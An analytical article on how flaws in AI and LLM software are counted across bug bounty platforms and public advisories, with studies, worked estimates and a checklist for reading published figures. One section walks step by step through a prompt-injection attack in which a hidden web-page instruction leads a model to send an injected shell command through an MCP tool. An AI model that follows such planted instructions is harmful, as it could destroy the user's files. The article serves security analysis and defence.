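All four of these companies sell security testing, so they benefit when customers worry about untested AI products. HackerOne's 2026 summary puts the 222% figure next to a question about how much of the reader's AI "has actually been tested like an attacker would", followed by a link to its AI red teaming service. The figure may still be accurate, but HackerOne chooses which categories to highlight and whether to publish a count or a percentage. Reporting a 557% rise helps it sell more tests than describing the same rise as 7 reports to 46 would.

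Its data are still worth using because they include only valid reports and cover banks, shops and government agencies as well as technology companies. Comparing categories within a single edition also avoids some of the problems with changing baselines, so the doubling of prompt injection's share in 2025 is better evidence than the apparent 4% growth in AI reports the following year.

AI flaws earned researchers about 2.6% of HackerOne's bounties in 2025, the year of the supposed surge. This is the least dramatic figure and may be the most believable, because it doesn't help HackerOne sell its services. HackerOne could clear up much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing separate figures for valid reports and rewards for AI flaws, as it already does for cross-site scripting.

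## Checking bounty figures against public security advisories

HackerOne publishes growth rates for AI flaws but not the reports behind them, so outsiders can't check how it classified the flaws. Security advisories are public, so anyone can read one, see what went wrong and dispute the label. System prompt leakage and misinformation both grew faster on HackerOne than AI flaws as a whole, but neither appears in a sample of 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand.

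### The GitHub advisory study

GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source software and keeps a public database of security advisories about it. Shifat and colleagues searched the entries from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "gpt", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 matches.

A keyword search also picks up software that has little to do with language models, so they sorted the 133 affected packages by hand. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, would have no purpose without their LLM features. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that people often use alongside LLMs, such as databases. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had no real connection to LLMs.

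Three of the most common CWE types across all 295 advisories are much older than chatbots. Code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run code of their choosing, was the most common, with 24 advisories. Command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. In command injection, an attacker adds an extra command to one the program was already going to run. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds objects from stored data without checking it and may run code hidden inside.

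These leads are small. Code injection accounts for only 8% of the advisories, which cover 99 CWE types. The counts also overlap, because one advisory can have several CWE labels. For example, at least one of the 19 advisories labelled as operating-system command injection, a narrower type, is also among the 22 labelled as code injection.

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new kinds of coding mistake in LLM software. That's probably right, but their count of CWE types could hardly have revealed one. Other people had already chosen those labels from a catalogue of known weaknesses, so a new kind of mistake would have received the closest existing label.

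Shifat and colleagues examined the role of language models in the flaws by randomly sampling 100 of the 260 advisories that affected LLM packages or tools often used with them. Two annotators read each advisory and assigned it one or more categories from the 2025 OWASP list.

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
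| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to 136 because 37 advisories have more than one label. The annotators marked others "miscellaneous" because they fit no category. The published counts of labels and label pairs imply that there were 15 to 20 of these. So OWASP's list, which is meant for LLM applications, leaves out perhaps a sixth of the published flaws in LLM software.

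The annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. But with only 100 advisories, counts of 20, 18, 17 and 17 are too close to rank. Only supply chain is clearly ahead, and its lead depends on what the label means.

### From a prompt to a command

An advisory from September 2025 shows why a single flaw can be given several labels. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), a copy of the record in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in a small package for building Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way of connecting language models to tools. One tool in the package finds which program is using a network port. The model supplies the port number, and the tool pastes it into a command that the computer's shell runs.

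An attack would work like this:

1. The attacker gets the model to read a hidden instruction, for example on a web page.
2. The model follows it and calls the tool, but gives a port number followed by a semicolon and a second command.
3. The tool pastes all of this into its command line without checking it.
4. The shell treats the semicolon as the end of the first command and runs the second, which could delete the user's files.

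The hidden instruction is a prompt injection. Pasting the model's output into a command without checking it is improper output handling, and letting the model reach the shell through a tool is excessive agency. Shifat and colleagues found that combination in 7 of the 100 and use this advisory to illustrate it. The record's CWE labels cover only command injection.

The fix doesn't involve the model either. OSV recommends a different function that passes the port as a separate piece of data, so that the shell never gets to interpret it. (The code quoted in the advisory also declares that the port must be a number. If the server enforces that before it runs the tool, the attack as described would fail. The advisory doesn't discuss this, and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.)

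Such overlaps make it hard to compare these labels with a platform's statistics. Of the 12 advisories that Shifat and colleagues label as improper output handling, 10 also involve prompt injection. If a platform gave each report only one type, and always chose prompt injection when it applied, it would count at most 2 of the 12 as improper output handling, and both counts would be correct.

### What "supply chain" means here

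Shifat and colleagues' example of a supply chain attack is an ordinary bug in a package's own code. CIRCL's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025) describes the flaw, which is in version 0.7.2 of spacy-llm, a package for using LLMs in text processing. An attacker who can put their own text into one of its templates can run code. The phrase "supply chain attack" suggests that someone tampered with a component before it reached users, which did not happen here.

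A vulnerability in spacy-llm is a supply chain problem for a company whose product includes the package. By that reasoning, all 100 advisories should have the supply chain label, because every reviewed advisory in GitHub's database is about a package that other software can include. The annotators gave the label to 44, and it isn't obvious why they didn't give it to the other 56.

The "supply chain" label also doesn't help a developer much, because it doesn't identify what kind of mistake to look for. The 44 advisories cover 37 of the 55 CWE types in the sample, including operating-system command injection, which comes up nine times, and missing authentication, which comes up six times.

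A narrower definition of "supply chain" gives a much smaller share. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, control a browser and answer messages on its user's behalf. They used "supply chain" only for advisories about plugins and "skills" (files of instructions that extend the agent) that users install from elsewhere. Only 28 advisories, or 6%, qualified. One concerned a malicious skill that someone had distributed to users, which is much closer to what most people mean by the term. Some of the gap between 6% and 44% may exist because OpenClaw is a single product, but most of it probably comes from the definition.

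The 44% is better read as a reminder that flaws in shared components spread to the products built on them. That is a real problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 63,243 services on the public internet that ran open-source LLM software, and found that 45.6% were using a version with at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Unlike Copilot's customers, the people running these services have to install each fix themselves. (About a fifth of the advisories Shifat and colleagues found had no fix to install when they collected the data.)

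### Flaws that need the model

Sorting packages by hand, as Shifat and colleagues did, shows which flaws are in AI software but not which of them involve AI. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They call a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it requires the model to do something, such as write code that the software then runs, choose a tool or its input, or produce text that the software displays or processes unsafely. They call other flaws in LLM systems "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities.

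An attacker could once plant code in a model file for Transformers, a widely used library, and the code would run as soon as someone loaded the file. The attack didn't require the model to generate any text, so this is an ecosystem flaw. In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, the attack depended on the model, because an attacker could get it to write a malicious formula that the software then evaluated.

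Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components eligible for bounties on huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They searched for these components in three public vulnerability databases and found 2,888 flaws after removing duplicates. Five researchers judged each flaw independently, then discussed their disagreements. They classed 41 flaws as needing the model, 75 as ecosystem flaws, and the other 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs.

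So only 1.4% of the flaws needed the model, but this understates the share in LLM software, because huntr's list also covers general machine learning and computing tools. Dividing 41 by the 116 LLM-related flaws gives 35%, which is almost certainly too high. Wang and colleagues found 431 conventional flaws in just 77 LLM projects, including some of the same software, so the other 75 can't be close to a full count of conventional flaws in the ecosystem. Ma and colleagues built their dataset to test automatic repair tools, and may have kept only flaws they could reproduce. The 41 is also a minimum, since they left out cases where the evidence was unclear.

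In 20 of those 41 cases, the software ran code or a formula that the model had written, and in 7 it ran a database query. Another 7 involved the model's use of tools, 4 the display of its output, and 3 the way other software read that output. In every case the harm came from what the software did with the model's output, and none of these groups would cover a model that merely gives a false answer.

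Just over half of the 41 flaws are rated critical, a much higher share than among ecosystem flaws. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper's abstract gives 15.5 percentage points and its main text gives 28.8. Most of the 41 flaws involve running code that an attacker can influence, which is among the most serious kinds of software flaw, so the higher share doesn't show that a flaw becomes more dangerous when a model is involved.

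Separating the two kinds does help with planning repairs. Developers' fixes for flaws that needed the model changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for ecosystem flaws. One reason is that blocking suspicious words isn't enough. In LlamaIndex, where the model writes database queries, a repair tool added a filter for dangerous keywords that also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". The developers instead configured the database to refuse dangerous operations, whatever query the model wrote.

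Wang and colleagues' study is a useful comparison because 348 of the 529 flaws it covers were reported to huntr. They class 18.5% of the 529 as specific to LLMs, but that share includes problems such as unsafe loading of model files, which Ma and colleagues would call ecosystem flaws. Only 24 of the 529 (4.5%) involve prompt injection.

| Study | Flaws examined | Software | Closest measure of flaws that go through the model |
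|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 | 230 components, many of them not built for LLMs | 1.4% need the model |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 | OpenClaw | 2.3% are in what the model reads |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 77 LLM projects | 4.5% involve prompt injection |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 | LLM packages and tools used with them | 18% involve prompt injection |

Some of this spread comes from differences in method. Suwansathit and colleagues put each advisory under one part of the system, so a prompt injection that ends in a shell command may count as a flaw in the command filter. Shifat and colleagues could give an advisory every label that applied. The Shifat sample is also newer than the Wang sample, which ends in 2024, and tools that let models take actions have spread since then. But even in the Shifat sample, 82 of the 100 advisories have no prompt injection label.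 An attacker can exploit most published flaws in open-source AI software without manipulating a model.

### Two missing categories

None of the 100 advisories covers system prompt leakage or misinformation. This doesn't strictly contradict HackerOne's increases of 557% and 455%, respectively, because a fast-growing category can still be tiny. The gap could also come from differences in sample size, labels, products or each record's inclusion rules.

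The effect of sample size is easy to calculate. Suppose 3% of all such advisories were about system prompt leakage. The chance that a random sample of 100 would contain none is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. By the usual standard, then, a count of zero rules out a true share much above 3%, but it's quite compatible with 1% or 2%. (The limit is slightly tighter for the 260 advisories that Shifat and colleagues drew from, since they read more than a third of them. Up to about six of the 260 could still be about leakage.)

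Whether this resolves the discrepancy depends on how common system prompt leakage is among HackerOne's AI reports, which its growth rates don't show. If about 1.6% of those reports concern leakage, a sample of 100 with the same mix would include no leakage cases about one time in five, so their absence would need little explanation. If the share is 16%, the chance of finding none is about one in 37 million.

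Label choice could explain some of the missing system prompt leaks, but not the missing misinformation. An annotator might reasonably have filed a leaked system prompt under sensitive information disclosure, which has 17 advisories. Shifat and colleagues published their labels, so anyone could reread those 17 to check. A false answer doesn't resemble any other category closely enough to be filed elsewhere in the same way.

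The products seem to matter more. A system prompt belongs to a finished product, such as a bank's support chatbot. An open-source library usually has no secret prompt to leak, and if it comes with prompts, anyone can read them in its source code. Similarly, the vLLM package runs whatever model its user loads, so if that model gives a false answer, such as a wrong date, vLLM's maintainers have nothing to fix.

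The huntr reports offer a rough test of this, because huntr pays for reports, as most HackerOne programmes do, but covers open-source software, as GitHub does. If bounties alone produced HackerOne's mix of flaws, huntr's reports should show a similar mix, but they don't. Even if all 98 of the LLM-specific flaws that Wang and colleagues identified came from huntr, at least 250 of the 348 huntr reports, or 72%, would be conventional flaws. The root causes of huntr's reports also don't include leaked system prompts or false answers. This is good evidence that the type of product matters, although huntr's rules may also exclude such reports.

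GitHub's admission rules have much the same effect. Before an advisory counts as reviewed, GitHub checks it and matches it to a package and the affected versions. A chatbot's false answer has no affected version. EchoLeak has a CVE, but Copilot isn't a package that developers can install, so EchoLeak wouldn't qualify either. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, a 2026 study, found that GitHub had reviewed only 23,563 of 288,604 advisories, or 8.2%, which gives an idea of how much the rules leave out. On HackerOne, by contrast, a report of a false answer can count as valid if the company accepts it.

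Because GitHub's rules admit only flaws in packages, the advisory data can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the products. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) holds the product fixed by comparing what people reported about OpenClaw in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. The Reddit posts often described how a running agent behaved and involved about two weaknesses each, while the GitHub issues gave more detail about the code and involved about one each. So problems with the same software look different in the data depending on where people report them.

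Differences in products and admission rules probably explain most of the gap between the advisories and HackerOne's figures, and would explain all of it for misinformation. The gap therefore can't prove that HackerOne's figures are wrong. Still, the advisories show that maintainers of LLM packages should worry about command injection well before system prompt leakage, whatever the growth rates on HackerOne.

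Like bounty figures, advisory figures depend on where researchers look. OpenClaw's 470 advisories appeared in eleven weeks, and they outnumber those Shifat and colleagues found for all LLM-related software in 13 months. The eleven weeks began with a coordinated audit that produced 73 of the advisories. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories of all kinds between January and late September 2026, 629 of them for OpenClaw. Each of the previous three years had fewer than 3,700 in total.

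Shifat and colleagues stopped collecting data just before that surge, so their percentages may already be out of date. About half of the OpenClaw advisories concern the gateway that connects its parts or the checks on who may send it messages. A sample from late 2026 would probably include many more flaws of that kind, but still no advisories about false answers.

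## Correcting counts for scope, effort and repeated reports

A category of flaw can have few reports because AI products rarely have that flaw, or because most cases drop out before they reach the published total. A simple model separates the two explanations:

*expected valid reports = weaknesses present × chance that someone looks × chance that they find it × chance that they report it × chance that the company accepts it*

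Each chance applies only to the cases that survived the step before.

Suppose AI products contain 100 prompt injection weaknesses and 100 jailbreaks. Researchers look in the right place for 30% of them, find half of those and report 80% of what they find, which gives 12 reports in each class (100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). These figures are illustrative, but the vendor policies that Piao and colleagues studied imply rough acceptance rates of 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. At those rates, companies would accept 8.5 of the 12 prompt injection reports and 3.2 of the 12 jailbreak reports. Scope alone would make prompt injection look 2.6 times as common as jailbreaks, even though there are 100 of each.

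Unequal effort can widen that gap or reverse it.

| Illustrative case | Prompt injections accepted | Jailbreaks accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies accept everything | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Companies apply the two acceptance rates | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, but researchers look for jailbreaks half as often | 8.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| The same, but researchers look for jailbreaks three times as often | 8.5 | 9.7 | 0.9 |

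The last case is plausible, because people can try jailbreaks without technical training, and safety reports outnumbered security reports on HackerOne in 2024.

The acceptance rates are also shares of policies rather than reports, so a small startup's policy counts as much as Google's. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes, and they probably attract more attempts than most of the other vendors combined. The chance that a company accepts a given jailbreak report could therefore be well below 27%.

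Scope affects the earlier steps too, because researchers read the rules before they start. If a refusal to pay for jailbreaks halves both the chance that anyone looks for one and the chance that a person who finds one reports it, the ratio rises from 2.6 to about 10.5.

In principle, one can estimate the total number of weaknesses by dividing the number of valid reports by the combined chance of getting through all four steps. For jailbreaks that chance is 3.2% with the inputs above, so three valid reports would imply about 93 weaknesses. If researchers look for only 10% of jailbreaks instead of 30%, the same three reports imply about 280. Nobody knows the true share to within a factor of three, so this is a poor way to estimate totals. The calculation is impossible when a company accepts no reports of a type of flaw, as with most false answers.

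The model is more useful for testing a ranking. Suppose a platform publishes 30 prompt injections and 10 jailbreaks. Scope could account for a ratio of 2.6, so if the two weaknesses were equally common, researchers would need to put only about 15% more effort into prompt injection to produce these counts. If the counts were 100 and 10, they would need to put in nearly four times as much effort, which makes that ranking much harder to explain by scope and effort alone.

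### What draws researchers to one flaw over another

Money is the most obvious influence on effort. Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that conventional bounty programmes increase the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than internal security work. Valid reports fell after HackerOne's customers cut their rewards, which fits that finding.

But researchers care about what they can expect to earn, which may fall even if the advertised reward stays the same. A $1,000 bounty is worth $800 to someone with an 80% chance of reporting the flaw first, and $200 to someone with a 20% chance. HackerOne's Kara Sprague told Help Net Security that AI tools are increasing competition to report routine flaws first. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Skilled researchers could therefore move to other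 kinds of flaw even if a company doesn't change its rewards.

New programmes attract an early rush of reports, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The developers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, opened their bounty in 2019. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, suggests that its first five years may have used up the "low-hanging fruit". If a chatbot's first year of reports were compared with a browser's tenth, the difference would mostly reflect how long each programme had been running.

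Publicity also affects which flaws researchers look for. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that when curl announces a batch of CVEs, researchers immediately feed them to AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. One published flaw can therefore lead to reports of several more of the same type, even if other types are just as common. EchoLeak may have had a similar effect on the search for hidden instructions in email. If so, a run of such reports after June 2025 would partly reflect the publicity EchoLeak received.

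A company's own effort can produce even larger swings in the counts. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update for March 2026 and 966 in September's, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. TechRadar links the rise to AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which Microsoft began using around April. Most of those flaws had probably been there all along, so the increase surely doesn't mean Microsoft's products became twelve times less secure.

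### What counts as one flaw

In November 2026, Anthropic sent curl's developers their first results from OSS-Scanner, a service they had signed up for that uses AI to search open-source code for security flaws. The single automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says he filed the 45 claims as separate issues. The curl team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs", meaning real mistakes that don't endanger security. Three weren't bugs. The remaining claim was the reverse of the truth, and the scanner's suggested fix would have created the flaw it reported.

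That email could be counted as 1 submission, 45 reports, 41 real problems or 5 vulnerabilities. All four counts are accurate, but comparing curl's 45 with another project's 5 would be misleading if the two projects counted different things.

Prompt injection makes it harder to decide what to count as one vulnerability, because many different prompts can exploit the same cause. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email, a calendar entry or a web page, in any language, and the model makes the same mistake each time. A fix may block one route without removing the cause. For example, blocking the images that EchoLeak used wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak.

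The choice of unit can change which category comes first. Imagine an AI assistant with 26 valid reports:

| Kind of flaw | Reports | Routes that need a separate fix | Underlying causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Command injection | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Missing access check | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 12 prompt injections use different wording but only four routes to cause harm: loading an image, following a link, sending an email and changing a calendar. All four work because the model can't reliably distinguish the content it processes from instructions. The eight command injections are in eight tools whose code was copied from two faulty templates. Each missing access check is a separate oversight.

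Prompt injection ranks first by number of reports, command injection by number of routes, and missing access checks by number of causes. A company that merges reports more aggressively in one category than in another can produce almost any ranking, probably without meaning to. Google's reward panel, for example, may split or merge reports.

Counting one flaw per separate fix is probably the best default. The count matches the work developers have to do, and a researcher can't inflate it by rewording a prompt. But it hides the single cause behind the four routes, so a company should also publish the number of causes, if known. Counting only causes would be too coarse, since prompt injection would always count as one flaw, however many routes an attacker had.

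Incomplete fixes can lead a company to count the same flaw twice. TechRadar describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. If a second researcher finds the remaining route, the company may record it as a new vulnerability. The test covered only AI-written patches, so the rate for human developers could be quite different. Still, a category with many difficult fixes may collect extra reports for that reason alone.

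### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Duplicate reports help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists similarly estimate how many fish are in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the lake probably has few other fish.

The same sum works for flaws. Suppose two teams test a product separately. The first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, of which 15 are the same. The second team found 15 of the first team's 60 flaws, or 25%. If it also found 25% of all the flaws in the product, its 50 findings imply a total of 200:

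*estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200*

Together the teams found 95 different flaws (60 + 50 − 15), so an estimated 105 remain. The estimate is fairly imprecise because the teams shared only 15 findings. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 130 to 260 total flaws, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

These assumptions rarely hold. The most doubtful one is that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Researchers read the same blog posts, use the same tools and try the same easy attacks first, so they tend to find the same flaws. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate of total flaws too low.

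The error can be large. Suppose the product has 480 flaws, 80 easy and 400 hard. The first team finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, for a total of 40 + 20 = 60. The second finds 35% of the easy ones and 5.5% of the hard ones, for a total of 28 + 22 = 50. If the teams work independently within each group, they should share about 14 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The counts are again 60, 50 and 15, so the method still gives 200, although the true total is 480.

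AI tools probably make this worse. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, HAProxy maintainer Willy Tarreau argues that it's pointless to keep a flaw secret until it's fixed if widely available tools can find it, because someone else may publish it the next day. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that people who rely on the same few models also share their blind spots. If two teams with 60 and 50 findings used the same model and had 45 findings in common, the estimated total would fall from 200 to 67. A company might find that reassuring even though it had paid two teams for what was effectively one test.

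Ordinary bounty data can also make the estimate too high, because companies fix flaws between reports. In the earlier example, a product has 200 flaws and the first team finds 60. If the company fixes 20 of those before the second team starts, 180 remain. A second team that finds a quarter of them will have 45 findings, including 10 of the first team's 40 unfixed flaws. The estimate is then 60 × 45 ÷ 10 = 270, compared with the original 200. Specialisation also raises the estimate, because a team that tests only websites and a team that tests only models will find few of the same flaws.

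The estimate also depends on triage, and rises to 300 if triagers fail to recognize 5 of the 15 shared findings as duplicates.

Live hacking events would suit the method. A company could give two groups the same product for the same few days, stop them from conferring and fix nothing until the end. It could then publish how many flaws each group found and how many both found, without revealing details of the flaws. Google and Microsoft publish the number of reports and the amount of rewards for their events, but those two numbers aren't enough for the calculation.

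### What AI-assisted reports have done to the totals

Researchers now use AI to find flaws in many kinds of software, and the best public record of how this affects vulnerability reports comes from curl. In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% were "AI slop" and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% did.

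The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It reopened submissions through HackerOne after a one-month break, still without rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reported. Those ratios allow a rough reconstruction:

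| Period | Reports a year, at that period's rate | Confirmed share | Confirmed vulnerabilities a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 80 | About 15% | About 12 |
| 2025 | About 180 | About 5% | About 9 |
| Spring 2026 | About 365 | 15–16% | About 55 to 60 |

(The middle row is the shakiest. Two reports a week would be only about 100 a year and five confirmed vulnerabilities, so either the pace picked up later in 2025 or Stenberg's comparisons are loose.)

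The share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed fell by two thirds in 2025, but the number of real vulnerabilities may have fallen by only a quarter. The share fell mostly because of an increase in worthless reports, which took up the developers' time but provided no information about curl's code.

Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the recovery was mainly due to better tools, rather than the end of the bounty. He said many other projects had seen the same change, including some that don't use HackerOne. The number of reports also rose even though the bounty had ended, probably because AI has made flaws so easy to find that public credit is enough of a reward for many people.

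HackerOne's figures mostly describe a later period than the curl experience they appear to contradict. HackerOne says submissions across its platform grew 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, while the share it confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says the platform had seen slop earlier but that the increase now reflected real vulnerabilities. Reports to curl had also improved by March.

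If submissions rose 76% and the valid share held steady, as HackerOne says, valid reports should also have risen by about 76%. But HackerOne's yearly total rose only about 9% between its last two annual reports. Both figures could be right if the 76% compares a single month or quarter with the year before, or if the yearly total covers a period that ended before most of the surge. Applying the 76% increase to a whole year's valid reports would probably give far too high a count.

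A steady average can also hide programmes that are struggling. Elastic, a software company with a programme on HackerOne, says its signal-to-noise ratio dropped in the first half of 2026. Companies that stop their programmes drop out of the average, along with their invalid reports. Nextcloud paused its bounty in April 2026 because of low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Computing also reports that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality.

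The Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*. It accepted 4,700, which was 48% more than in the same nine months of 2025. Because the first increase is measured against a full year and the second against nine months, the gap between them understates how much faster reports grew than acceptances. If reports arrived evenly through 2025, the platform accepted about 52% of them that year and 26% in 2026, though some of the 2026 reports may still have been waiting for triage. So the steady share that HackerOne describes doesn't hold on every platform.

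Wordfence runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress, the software behind many websites. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share of submissions whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. Total submissions had risen 453% since October.

AI-assisted reports can't account for all of that growth. For every 100 reports in October there were about 553 in the spring. If 66% of those involved AI, the other 34% came to about 188. So even if nobody had used AI in October, reports without it would have nearly doubled. Either more people joined the programme for other reasons, or some reporters used AI without mentioning it.

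Self-reported shares of AI use need some caution. When curl added a question about AI to its form, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to it, according to LWN. Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, and says they therefore have no reason to lie. That makes its 66% more believable than answers to curl's question, but Wordfence doesn't say how many of the reports were valid, so its figures show a change in how people work, not whether they found more real flaws.

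Node.js and HackerOne have responded to the surge in reports with new rules, which also affect the statistics. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that since February 2026, new researchers without a HackerOne track record can't use the platform to report flaws in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* says the company now requires identity checks for bounty programmes and uses AI agents to close clear-cut reports automatically. It also says the ratio of good reports to bad ones is improving, though some of that improvement could come from the checks rather than from better research.

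Curl's newest rule could keep almost all of its new vulnerabilities from being counted in HackerOne's data. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low and medium severity flaws publicly on GitHub. If they send one to HackerOne anyway, curl closes the report as "informative", even when the vulnerability is real. Curl hasn't published a high severity CVE since October 2023, so nearly all of its real flaws now belong on GitHub. Someone who looked only at HackerOne might wrongly conclude that curl had almost no vulnerabilities.

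The standard for what counts as a vulnerability is also changing. Stenberg says curl now dismisses unlikely flaws that it would once have rated low severity. Some of the 36 "just bugs" in Anthropic's email might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

Severity ratings could also drift if people let AI models assign them. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models 240 bug bounty reports from huntr and compared the models' severity ratings with those that companies and researchers had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt was right 49.6% of the time, while always answering "medium" would have been right 39% of the time. With every model and prompt, at least 45% of the scores were too high. When given an example to work from, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low severity reports.

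The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are old, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings for curl as low severity, so its mistake was calling them vulnerabilities at all. But HackerOne reports that critical and high severity flaws rose to 32% of the total, from the usual 26 to 28%. It is hard to tell whether this means software got worse without knowing how much AI models contributed to the ratings.

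### How better tools change the mix of flaws

Sprague says AI is good at finding familiar types of bug but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Using AI to find bugs can therefore change the mix of reports even if the products stay the same.

Suppose a group of AI products has 100 command injection flaws, which follow a recognisable pattern, and 100 permission flaws, which people can recognise only if they know what each user should be allowed to do. In the first year, researchers find 10% of each type. A new tool then raises the yearly chance of finding each command injection flaw to 40% and each permission flaw to 12%. Developers fix every flaw researchers find and add no new ones.

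| Year | Command injections found | Permission flaws found | Command injection's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the tool | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 36 | 11 | 77% |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| 4 | 13 | 8 | 61% |

Reports of command injection rise 260% in the second year, even though the products contain fewer of these flaws than before because developers have been fixing them. By the end of the fourth year, about 19 command injection flaws remain, compared with about 61 permission flaws. Command injection still has the most reports, so a company that set its budget by report counts would keep spending most of its money on the less common flaw.

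Something like this depletion happened at curl. AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Someone then scanned the code with Mythos, which reported about twenty bugs in addition to five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one of the five. Stenberg points out that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. The counts therefore can't show that Mythos is a worse tool or that curl's code was worse the year before.

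Tools can also raise the number of false claims in a category. *AI in Vulnerability Discovery* (Cashdollar and Lefton, 2026) describes a false report from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, of a command injection flaw in firmware from the camera maker Vivotek, with a claimed severity of 9.8 out of 10. The code did insert a user's input into a command, which is the usual pattern for this flaw, but the input had to be a whole number, so it couldn't carry a second command. If a busy triager accepted such reports, the category that the tool recognises best would also gain the most false entries.

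Researchers' choices may shift the mix of reported bugs in the opposite direction. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named business logic flaws, such as the refund example, as their fastest-growing category, presumably because routine bugs have become less profitable. So the use of AI tools doesn't imply a simple correction to the figures, such as dividing every command injection count by three.

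For AI products, the effect is probably strongest in open-source packages, where a tool can scan all the code. Outsiders can't scan the code behind Copilot or ChatGPT in the same way. A growing gap between advisories for open-source AI software and reports about hosted assistants could therefore come from this difference in access to code.

### A checklist for published figures

These questions apply to any figure about flaws in AI products, whether it comes from a company, a platform or a news report.

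1. Does it count flaws in AI products, or flaws that people found with AI? Wordfence's 66% is about the second.
2. What counts as one? Submissions, valid reports, rewarded reports, fixes and CVEs can differ by a factor of ten or more.
3. What were the starting number and the period? Two percentages may have different base years.
4. Which products and flaws did the rules exclude, and did the rules change during the period? A zero in an excluded category means nothing.
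5. How much searching took place? Look for the number of programmes, researchers or hours. If none is available, work out how unequal the effort would have to be to reverse the ranking.
6. Did a reward increase, a live event, a new programme or a famous flaw draw people to this category?
7. Who decided that the reports were valid and how severe they were, and did that standard change?
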